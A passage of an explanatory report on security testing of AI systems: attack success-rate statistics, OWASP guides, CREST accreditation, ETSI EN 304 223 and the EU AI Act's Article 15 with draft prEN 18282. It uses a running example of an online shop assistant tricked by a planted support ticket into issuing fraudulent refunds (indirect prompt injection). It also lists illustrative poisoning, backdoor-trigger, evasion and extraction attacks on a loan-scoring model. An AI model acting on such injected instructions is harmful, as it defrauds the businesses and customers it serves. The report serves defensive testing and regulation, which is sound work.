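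The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report how often an attack worked and how to reproduce it, rather than a single pass or fail. It also warns against dismissing a rare outcome that would do serious harm. A finding's severity therefore depends on the success rate, the damage from one success, and how many times an attacker can try. A cap on refund requests per account would reduce the shop's losses even if the success rate stayed at 5%.

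The report should give the counts as well as the percentage. Three successes in 60 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Small numbers of attempts are most misleading in retests. Suppose the shop rewrites the model's instructions and the tester tries the attack another 20 times without success. If the change did nothing and each attempt still has a 5% chance of working, the fix would pass this retest about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To keep the chance of missing an attack with success rate *p* at or below *α*, a tester needs at least ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*) attempts. If *p* and *α* are both 5%, the tester needs 59 attempts. A script can run that many with little effort, so there is little excuse for stopping at 20.

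The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the application reuses saved replies, sending the same message 59 times may amount to one attempt. Repetition also measures only how reliably one wording works, while an attacker will look for the best wording. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests varying the attack with synonyms, encodings and changes of format. Testers should then report the results for each version, because an average can obscure a version that works. If one wording out of 500 works every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.2%.

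A result also needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The guide tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system, and to send attacks through its filters instead of directly to the model. It treats gaps in coverage as findings, so if nobody tested the courier's plugin, the testers should tell the client in the report.

None of the launch reports gives a minimum number of attempts or a success rate that CREST would treat as a finding. A single threshold for every test would be a mistake, since a 5% chance of a rude reply matters much less than a 5% chance of a fraudulent refund. But if CREST leaves the choice entirely to firms, two accredited testers could examine the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions. Buyers would benefit from agreeing the number of attempts in the contract.

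### Public test guides

The launch reports don't name a guide that applicants must follow, but firms can choose from several free ones. OWASP's AI Testing Guide is the closest to a test manual, though OWASP still classes it as an incubator project. Kumar's *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025* dates version 1 to November 2025. The guide has separate tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. They include tests for direct prompt injection, through the chat, and for indirect injection, through something like the fraudster's ticket.

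OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard sets out what a secure system should have. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, at three levels of rigour. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most systems in live use, including those that process personal data, so this recommendation would cover the shop's assistant. A typical requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which a tester can check from the system's settings without attacking anything. One chapter covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data, where CyberCX's testers have seen a rise in authentication faults.

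A firm short of time could start with the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. For the 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more access or freedom than its job requires, ranked third. The shop's refund tool is an example. The list helps a tester decide what to try first, but it does not replace a testing method.

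Formal standards bodies have also published their own documents, such as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025). ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) shares a title with CREST's scheme but is a separate technical report. Because guidance in the field overlaps, OWASP, NIST and five other organisations formed a group in April 2026 to coordinate theirs, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026).

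### How often AI systems fail a test

The best figures come from CyberCX (2026), which announced in May that half of its penetration tests of AI applications had produced at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications. The *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* puts the web rate at 26% and counts critical and high-risk findings as severe. It draws on more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers from 2023 to 2025. The 50% figure seems to cover only 2025, when the web rate was 24.3%, so the gap within that year would be slightly wider.

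CyberCX's announcement doesn't give the number of AI tests, but we can estimate it roughly from the report. The firm carries out about 2,500 engagements a year, and its three most common services make up about three-quarters of them. That leaves about 600 for at least 20 other services, or around 30 each. If CyberCX ran 30 AI tests and half had a severe finding, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 32% to 68%. The whole interval is above the web figure, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though "double" is only approximate.

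Clients who commission tests are not a random sample of organisations with AI systems. According to Shadow AI Watch, organisations without regular tests probably have more severe weaknesses than CyberCX's clients. The bias could also run the other way if clients commission tests only for their higher-risk systems, such as an assistant that can move money rather than one that gives opening hours. Many web applications have also been tested and repaired several times, while an AI application may be undergoing its first test. CyberCX also has a commercial interest because it sells AI penetration tests.

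A rate of 50% is also not unusually high for a penetration test. CyberCX's testers reported severe findings in 71% of internal network tests and 78% of assessments of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions.

At Cobalt, another testing company, 32% of AI findings were high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall, according to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026). Cobalt counted findings and CyberCX counted tests, so their figures can't be combined, but both suggest that AI systems have more serious weaknesses than most of what these firms test.

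That is a good reason to test AI systems, but the case for accrediting the testers also depends on some firms missing flaws that others find. Neither company's figures measure that. CREST could measure it by giving several firms the same flawed assistant and comparing their reports.

### The first accredited firms

CREST had accredited four firms by 11 November, eleven weeks after the launch. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, names them as Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. Salivio also points out that accrediting a tester doesn't make the tested systems secure, since the client still has to fix what the tester finds.

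The four firms make up less than 1% of CREST's membership. None of them was among the first ten that CREST accredited for AI-enabled penetration testing, so a buyer who wants a supplier with both accreditations should check for each separately.

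## The ETSI standard and the UK code of practice

CREST's two sets of requirements apply to security firms, while the European Standard EN 304 223 applies to the companies that build and run AI systems. ETSI published it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It's free and 16 pages long, with 72 numbered provisions grouped under 13 principles. Nearly all of its wording comes from a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025.

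### From advice to a European Standard

The text goes back to November 2023, when the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, which were advisory and set no pass-or-fail requirements for companies.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began turning the advice into requirements in May 2024. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code that would assign actions to different groups in the AI supply chain and then go to an international standards body. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reported 123 replies, of which 80% supported the plan. Each of the 12 draft principles had the support of 83% to 90%. Hardly anyone would object to a principle such as securing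 the supply chain, so these figures are weak evidence of support for the detailed provisions, where disagreement is more likely.

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) followed on 31 January 2025. It added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and two new groups, "data custodians" and "affected entities". DSIT also commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, to write a guide to implementing the code. Officials from DSIT, the NCSC and the UK's data protection regulator reviewed the guide, according to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

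DSIT then submitted both documents to ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence. The committee writes standards for protecting AI systems and responds to EU policy requests on the subject. Its chair, Scott Cadzow, says in *Polish presidency AI workshop* that it also connects ETSI's separate groups on AI and cybersecurity. The committee finished a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after DSIT published the code. The implementation guide became a companion report, TR 104 128.

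The provisions in the later European Standard still match the UK code almost word for word. ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added notes on how the standard's groups correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act. Both texts define affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which is apparently a mistake for "indirectly affected".

The specification had to go through a vote outside the committee to become a European Standard. Issy Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK, collect comments and take part in the ballot. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted the standard.

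The most useful change at this stage was the removal of a list of other organisations' documents. In April, ETSI had listed 21 of them as "necessary for the application" of the specification, including ISO/IEC 27001, a draft NIST framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a software tool from Nvidia. A strict assessor could have asked a company with a simple chatbot how it had applied OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. The European Standard cites this kind of material only as background, so a company can conform by following the standard alone.

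The vote also gave each national body until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Estonia's body, EVS, made its edition valid from 31 December 2025. The Slovenian edition appeared on 6 January 2026, after a public enquiry. The standard remains voluntary, and the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so following it doesn't by itself count as compliance with EU law.

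National approval is stronger evidence that the standard was broadly accepted than that its text was read closely. Two cross-references in the final text seem to be the wrong way round. A provision on protecting sensitive data refers readers for details to clause 5.2.3, which is about suppliers, and the next provision refers them for open-source models to clause 5.2.2, which is about infrastructure and access to data. Neither cross-reference appears in the UK code.

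### The UK's promised update

DSIT (2025) promised to update its code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions once they existed. techUK, the trade association for the British technology industry, expected the new code "soon" in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). But in May 2026, the web page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no change since it was first published. The team responsible for cybersecurity policy moved to a new department in July, and the team's September bulletin, DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), has no item on the code.

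The UK doesn't appear to have updated its code of practice. The delay matters little to companies for now, because a company that meets either the code or the ETSI standard will almost certainly meet the other. But the code still recommends checking that suppliers follow "this Code of Practice", so a British customer and a German supplier could cite different documents in the same contract.

### Scope and roles

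ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and the fraud detector that CREST's testing scheme may leave out.

The ETSI standard is not meant for academics who create and test AI systems "only for research purposes" and will not deploy them. A university that studies a deliberately poisoned model in its laboratory can therefore ignore the standard. If the university puts the model on a public website, it has deployed the model and the exclusion no longer applies. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company's internal research, because ETSI mentions only academics.

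Most of the work falls to three groups.

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators deploy an AI system in their own infrastructure or maintain it. The term also covers contractors who do this for a client.
- Data custodians control who may use the data that the system depends on, and keep that data accurate and intact.

End-users and affected entities mainly receive information and help. The one exception is that ETSI requires end-users, along with everyone else, to protect sensitive data such as training data. This is odd because end-users include ordinary consumers, whose compliance a certifier could hardly check.

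One organisation can belong to several groups. Under DSIT's examples, an organisation that only uses AI components from other companies is likely to be a system operator. A security firm that runs a bought-in AI agent during penetration tests would therefore come under both this standard and CREST's Domain 7.

### "Shall" and "should"

DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement for the voluntary code and "should" as a recommendation, and ETSI's drafting rules make the same distinction. No law requires a company to meet the "shall" provisions, but a company must meet them to truthfully claim that it conforms. It doesn't have to follow the "should" provisions to make that claim.

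Two neighbouring provisions on monitoring require operators to keep logs but only recommend analysing them. The first begins, "System Operators shall log system and user actions", and the second begins, "System Operators should analyse their logs". A company that records every conversation with its chatbot would therefore meet the logging requirement even if it never looked at the records.

The table below gives an example of each kind for every principle, grouped by the five phases into which ETSI divides a system's life.

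| Phase and principle | Main groups | Example of a requirement | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: 1. Awareness | Operators, developers, custodians | Include AI security in staff training and tailor it to each role | Send out updates through several channels |
| Design: 2. Secure design | Operators, developers | Give the AI only the permissions on other systems that it needs | Encourage staff to report risks |
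| Design: 3. Threats and risks | Developers, operators | Tell operators about threats that the developer can't resolve | Keep reviewing the infrastructure |
| Design: 4. Human responsibility | Developers, operators | Where human oversight is a safeguard, build technical measures to support it | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
| Development: 5. Assets | Developers, operators, custodians | Keep an inventory of models, data and their connections | Be able to restore a known good state |
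| Development: 6. Infrastructure | Developers, operators | Publish a policy for people who want to report a vulnerability | Make sure cloud contracts support compliance |
| Development: 7. Supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it | None |
| Development: 8. Documentation | Developers | Record where public training data came from | Keep a log of changes to system prompts |
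| Development: 9. Testing | Developers, operators | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Deployment: 10. Communication | Mostly operators | Tell users how the system uses and stores their data | Help users during and after an incident |
| Maintenance: 11. Updates | Developers, operators | Provide security patches where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
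| Maintenance: 12. Monitoring | Developers, operators | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs |
| End of life: 13. Disposal | Developers, operators, with custodians | Securely delete data and settings when retiring a system | None |

Under the eighth principle, developers must document how they obtained public training data, and ETSI recommends recording the source's web address and the date of collection. If researchers discover that attackers had planted false pages on a site for two weeks in March, a developer with those details can find out within minutes whether its model learned from the pages, which it might otherwise have to guess.

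Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. Those 23 are concentrated in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, where only 4 of 15 provisions contain a "shall", compared with 45 of 57 in the other ten principles. The standard is therefore most flexible about the measures a company would use to find out whether its system is behaving safely.

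There are practical reasons to recommend some of these measures rather than require them. ETSI recommends monitoring a model's internal states, but a company that rents its model usually can't see them. It also recommends "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". CREST had accredited only four firms for such work by November, so requiring it might have prevented small companies from meeting the standard. The reason for not requiring anyone to read the logs is less clear.

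### A chatbot built on another firm's model

Suppose a broadband company wants a support chatbot. It rents a language model from an AI company, writes the chatbot's instructions, and connects the chatbot to its help articles, customer accounts and engineers' calendar.

The model firm is a developer and the broadband company is a system operator. The broadband company is probably also a developer, because it created an AI system even though it didn't create the model. However, DSIT's examples class an organisation that uses only third-party components as an operator. The distinction matters because some provisions, such as the audit trail of the system's design, apply only to developers. The broadband company would be wise to accept both roles, because the model firm doesn't know how the company connected the chatbot to the accounts and so can't document the connection.

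Each of them also has a data custodian. At the model firm, this is whoever controls the training data, and at the broadband company, it is the team in charge of customer records.

Before launch, the model firm has to test the model as part of a security assessment and put controls on its API (the interface for customers' software), such as limits on how quickly anyone can send requests. It must also tell the broadband company about threats it can't resolve, such as prompt injection. The broadband company must then warn the chatbot's users about them, which many companies would be reluctant to do.

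The broadband company has to write down what the chatbot is for and what could go wrong, investigate the firm that provides the model before relying on it, and run its own tests. It also has to limit the chatbot's permissions. The chatbot needs to read a customer's bill and book an engineer, but not change bank details, so it shouldn't have access to them.

The customer records team must keep an inventory of the data and protect it from unauthorised access. It might specify that the chatbot may open only the account of the customer who has logged in. ETSI recommends that the developer check that the finished system has such controls. If the company also trains the model on old support chats, it has adapted the model and is clearly a developer. The records team then has to decide whether a public chatbot is a suitable use for chats that contain names and addresses.

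Six months later, the model firm replaces the model with a newer one. The broadband company must tell customers before it updates the model, and re-run evaluations on the new one. However, the model firm only has to notify the broadband company of security updates. Early access to a changed model, which would give the company time to test it, is only recommended. If the model firm switches models overnight without warning, the broadband company can't tell its customers beforehand, as it is required to.

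The company could solve this with a contract that guarantees, say, 30 days' notice and continued access to the old version in the meantime. A large customer might get such terms, but a small one that signs up online with a credit card probably won't.

When the company retires the chatbot, it must involve the records team and securely delete the relevant data and configuration. The company can delete its own copies, but only the model firm can delete conversations stored on its servers, so the contract also needs to cover that deletion from the start.

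### Turning provisions into checks

The standard doesn't contain a test procedure. ETSI instead refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*, which it describes as guidance on how to "evaluate and validate AI systems". That description, from December 2025, is in the present tense, but in January 2026 techUK described the document as still in development. ETSI doesn't appear to have published it since.

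The equivalent document for ETSI's standard on internet-connected consumer devices gives an idea of what to expect. The manufacturer first declares which provisions it meets and explains how. An assessor then checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision and tests whether the real device matches the description. Similar checks for the broadband company's chatbot might look like the following illustrations, which do not come from ETSI.

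| Requirement | Check on paper | Check on the system | Would two assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Find and read the policy | Send in a test report and see whether anyone replies | Almost always |
| Log system and user actions | Read the list of recorded events | Book an engineer through the chatbot and find the booking in the log | Usually |
| Grant only the permissions needed | Compare the permissions with the chatbot's functions | Log in as the chatbot and try to change bank details | Usually, once they agree on its functions |
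| Withstand adversarial attacks | Read the analysis of likely attacks | Attack the chatbot repeatedly | Rarely, without an agreed pass mark |

A companion specification could help most with the last row. No system withstands every attack, and ETSI warns in the standard that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. But the standard doesn't set a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. A specification could set both, for example by requiring that none of 299 independent attempts succeed. This test would catch an attack with a 1% success rate about 95% of the time.

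Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, replaces one-off audits of AI systems with continuous assessment, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. The specification comes from a different ETSI committee and isn't specific to EN 304 223, but its approach would suit a chatbot whose model changes twice a year.

No accredited certifier seems to offer certification against EN 304 223 yet. BSI would be an obvious candidate because it is both a large certifier and the UK's national standards body. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI introduced several AI schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management, but not the ETSI baseline.

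A company can still declare that it conforms, or a customer can audit it. Certifiers could also write their own checks without waiting for ETSI, though their pass marks might then vary widely.

### A broad baseline and its critics

The UK government's main argument for a broad baseline is that everyone in the supply chain can use it. Hall writes that organisations can refer to it in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement, and that it makes each group's role clear. The broadband company could ask five model firms about the same provisions and compare their answers. With a single text, suppliers also don't have to answer a different questionnaire for every country. Participants in a discussion summarised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* wanted the code to match international standards to avoid duplicated work.

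General wording also lasts longer, which partly answers the objection from Knowles and colleagues' interviewees that techniques change too fast for standards. For example, no provision in EN 304 223 mentions AI agents, but the rule about unnecessary permissions applies to them just as it does to chatbots. At the ETSI (2026) security conference in October, Cadzow spoke about the standard as a baseline for agentic AI.

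Critics can reply that such a text is too general to certify. Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", whereas ETSI (2025) called them "high-level principles" when it announced the April specification. Each description fits part of the text. By a rough count, about 30 of the 49 provisions with a "shall" require a document, a process, training or a notice, none of which proves that a chatbot is secure.

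The provision on applying controls is a bigger problem for a certifier. System operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Suppose two broadband companies run identical chatbots. One considers a 1% chance of a leaked bill unacceptable and pays for a filter, while the other accepts the risk and does nothing. Both could argue that they meet the provision. This flexibility is reasonable in a guide to managing risk, but a customer who sees the same certificate on both websites would assume that the companies offer similar protection.

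The provisions also give little guidance on indirect prompt injection, the attack that matters most for chatbots. ETSI names it in the introduction, but the provision on analysing threats gives data poisoning and two privacy attacks as its examples. An assessor could still cover prompt injection under the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks, but an inexperienced one who worked from the examples might miss it.

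The objection is right about certificates, but there is still a case for the baseline. A baseline for every kind of AI has to be general, and more specific documents can set pass marks for particular systems. ETSI (2026) has announced one such report, TR 104 159, which will apply the principles to generative AI with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, so only part of it will help a company secure a support chatbot. A profile for chatbots and agents with access to customer accounts would be more useful to most businesses.

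Until such documents exist, the standard is more useful for writing contracts than for certification. A buyer can ask a supplier for evidence on each provision and make selected recommendations contractual obligations. The best ones to include are independent testing, regular log analysis, and a new security test after every major model update. DSIT may also have legislation in mind in the longer term, since ETSI's consumer-device standard also began as a UK code and parts of it later became UK law.

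## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and the standards behind it

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to protect certain AI systems against attack. The Act states this duty in a few sentences and relies on a European standard for the technical detail. As of December 2026, that standard is still a draft, and EU legislators have postponed the duty, partly because the standards were late.

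### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, recruitment, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. The second group can include AI systems that keep a product safe, if the product is covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A system that scores loan applicants is in the first group, but a bank's fraud detector would normally be in neither, because the Act exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring. A broadband company's support chatbot would also normally be in neither group.

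The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain that level throughout its life. Robustness mainly concerns accidents, such as when a loan-scoring model that learned from prosperous years misjudges applicants in a recession. Cybersecurity concerns attackers, such as a fraudster who finds an answer on the loan application that turns a refusal into an approval.

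The cybersecurity paragraph names five threats that providers must address "where appropriate". The examples below are illustrations.

| Named in Article 15 | Example in a loan-scoring system |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips invented records of repaid loans into the training data, so that the model favours a certain kind of applicant |
| Model poisoning | The provider builds on a downloaded model in which an attacker has hidden a trigger |
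| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant discovers that a small change to the job title produces an approval |
| Confidentiality attacks | A rival sends thousands of invented applications and uses the scores to copy the model |
| Model flaws | The model gives its best score whenever one field is blank, and a fraudster notices |

Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, though the list is open-ended and the general duty to resist attacks would cover it.

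A provider can't tell from Article 15 when it has done enough, because the article sets no failure rate and lists no tests. It requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that sentence doesn't mention cybersecurity. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 15 has no matching rule for security. A bank that buys the loan-scoring system will therefore learn how often it is right, but not necessarily how often an attack on it succeeds.

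The wording also leaves legal gaps. Article 15 protects against "unauthorised third parties", but a loan applicant is entitled to fill in the form, so it is arguable whether an applicant who games it counts as unauthorised. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares Article 15 with the technical literature and finds shortcomings in its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The analysis was meant to help the people who write the standards, where most of these questions will have to be settled.

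### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products covered by Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Both dates are fixed. If the cybersecurity standard isn't ready by December 2027, providers will have to comply with Article 15 without it.

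Many systems will be exempt from the requirement for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A loan-scoring system launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 15 for years, even as attackers learn new ways to manipulate it. The rule may also discourage security improvements, because a thorough redesign could count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply, though a routine patch probably wouldn't. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

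The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law in time for August 2028.

### How a standard gains legal force

The Act uses a method the EU has applied to product safety since 1985. Legislators write the essential requirements, and standards organisations work out the technical detail. For Article 15, the steps are as follows.

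1. The Commission requests a standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its request for the AI Act covers ten areas, one of which is cybersecurity.
2. CEN and CENELEC's joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry on the draft. The committee works through the comments, and the draft then goes to a formal vote.
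4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If a loan-scoring system built to the standard comes under suspicion, the authority has to show that its protection falls short. Providers may choose another method, but they then have to persuade the authority that their protection is "appropriate". The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page.

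The fourth step gives the Commission real control. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry opened in September 2025, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers, who advise on the law but don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft then in progress, partly to find problems that would otherwise lead to rejection at the end. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

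ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025) went through a European vote, but the Commission didn't request it. The text began as a UK code, and the Commission addressed its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no EU law, and the Official Journal doesn't appear to have cited the standard since. A citation would also be hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, which gave the lack of standards as a reason for delay seven months after ETSI had adopted EN 304 223.

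The provider of the loan-scoring system could still use EN 304 223 to organise its security work and show the results to an authority, but it would have to argue that those results satisfy Article 15.

### The draft on cybersecurity for AI systems

The standard meant for Article 15 is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, where "pr" marks a draft. A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* shows that it went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date, and labels it "Not Harmonized" next to the AI Act. In Lithuania, the public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July, according to the national page for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). The next steps are to close the enquiry and hold the formal vote, and there is no sign yet that the vote has begun.

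The draft treats each of the five threats in Article 15 under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For data poisoning, the provider of the loan-scoring system would need ways to keep invented records out and detect any that got in, and a plan for dealing with them. Before choosing measures, the provider has to describe how and where the system operates and identify its vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Afterwards it has to test the measures and document the whole process.

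The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name. Its definition of data poisoning also covers data that a system retrieves while in use, so the online shop's fake support ticket would count as both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. However, only about a page is dedicated to threats to generative AI, compared with about 11 pages for the five threats in the Act.

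A full clause on testing covers adversarial tests, attempts to extract confidential data, and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate attackers and may combine several methods. Testers must also state what they assume the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for weaknesses much faster than one who sees only its scores, so passing a test that assumes access only to scores is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker who has a copy.

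The draft says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works. EN 304 223 lacks such criteria, and they would matter a great deal to an assessor. But the subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it can hardly set a pass mark for each attack on each kind of system. It may instead leave providers to set and justify their own criteria. The committee could still change the subclause when it deals with the comments.

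prEN 18282 also lets providers use an alternative where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if they justify it in the technical documentation. EN 304 223 makes a similar exception for cost, but prEN 18282 is stricter because an authority or assessor can read the provider's reasons and reject them.

More fundamentally, the draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. Yet an attacker who steals an administrator's password can change loan decisions without knowing any machine learning, and Article 15 requires resilience against that too. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows prEN 18282 perfectly would still have to show that the rest of the system is secure.

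### Why the standard is late

The draft was due to enter enquiry on 27 August 2025 but did so more than eight months later. CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have explained this specific delay, but several causes of delay affected the whole programme.

The Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025. By then the Act had entered into force, in August 2024, and its original timetable was under way.

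JTC 21 also couldn't simply adopt international standards. The Commission prefers to use them where it can, but it found that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI, has different aims and definitions from the Act, and it asked for a new standard on quality management. The draft cybersecurity standard uses definitions from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

Reaching agreement also takes time, because each enquiry can produce many comments that the committee has to deal with before the vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for this stage. The calendar is also based on assumptions about when the supporting ISO/IEC standards will arrive, and JTC 21 doesn't control that timing.

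The January 2027 date for the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, looks optimistic because it allows only eight months from enquiry to publication. CEN-CENELEC's draft on quality management, *prEN 18286*, entered its enquiry in October 2025, and its catalogue entry also gives January 2027 for publication, 15 months later. If prEN 18282 also needed 15 months, it would appear in August 2027. The Commission would then have less than four months to review and cite it before Article 15 starts to apply, and providers would have almost no time to adapt their systems.

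### Is legal backing worth the wait?

Voluntary rules have been developed much faster. CREST took less than six months to go from a roundtable to rules it could assess, and the UK's code became a European Standard in just over ten months. Even if prEN 18282 appears in January, more than three years will have passed since the Commission's first request.

Because of the delay, companies designing loan-scoring systems today have to guess what the final standard will require, and small companies are less able to afford lawyers and consultants to help. People whose loan applications go through such systems wait longer for protection. The standard may also describe outdated attacks by the time it takes effect.

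Legal backing offers advantages that the faster schemes can't. A provider that follows the standard can sell in every EU country on the same evidence. If an authority questions the provider's work, it can refer to an agreed text instead of disputing the meaning of "appropriate" with the provider. A public body with no products to sell also checks the text before it takes effect, a safeguard that CREST's scheme lacks.

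Public review doesn't remove the influence of industry, though. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. CREST is more open on this point, since it publishes the names of most of its volunteers and their employers. CEN and CENELEC must, however, report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society, and people outside the standards bodies can comment during the public enquiry. But few outsiders have the time to comment on a technical draft of more than 50 pages. Lithuania's enquiry page for prEN 18282 showed no comments, although that count may predate the deadline.

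On balance, high-risk systems justify the slower process. A loan applicant can't choose the bank's scoring system or ask to see its security tests, so voluntary promises between the bank and its supplier offer little protection. The argument would be much weaker for a support chatbot. Still, the European Commission should be ready to use the alternative described on its *Article 41* page. It may adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own that can stand in for standards under certain conditions. If prEN 18282 hasn't passed its vote by spring 2027, waiting longer to start on these specifications would put the December date at risk.

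In the meantime, providers can work from the draft. Its main headings are unlikely to change because its structure closely follows Article 15. A company that has already listed its vulnerabilities and tested its defences will have most of the evidence it needs under any final version.

### Who checks compliance

For most high-risk systems in Annex III, no outsider checks compliance before the product goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes a procedure called "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system and documents against the Act and declares that they comply. Fewer cases involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor that an EU state has designated. The table combines these procedures with the changes in the Omnibus.

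| System | Who assesses it before sale | From |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as loan scoring and recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
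| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

Oddly, CREST's voluntary scheme requires more outside review than the Act does here. A penetration testing firm that applies for CREST's AI accreditation has to show its documents to an outside assessor, while a company that uses an algorithm to decide who can borrow money doesn't have to show its security measures to anyone before launch. The company does face legal consequences if its declaration is wrong, which is a stronger incentive than losing accreditation, but only if an authority investigates.

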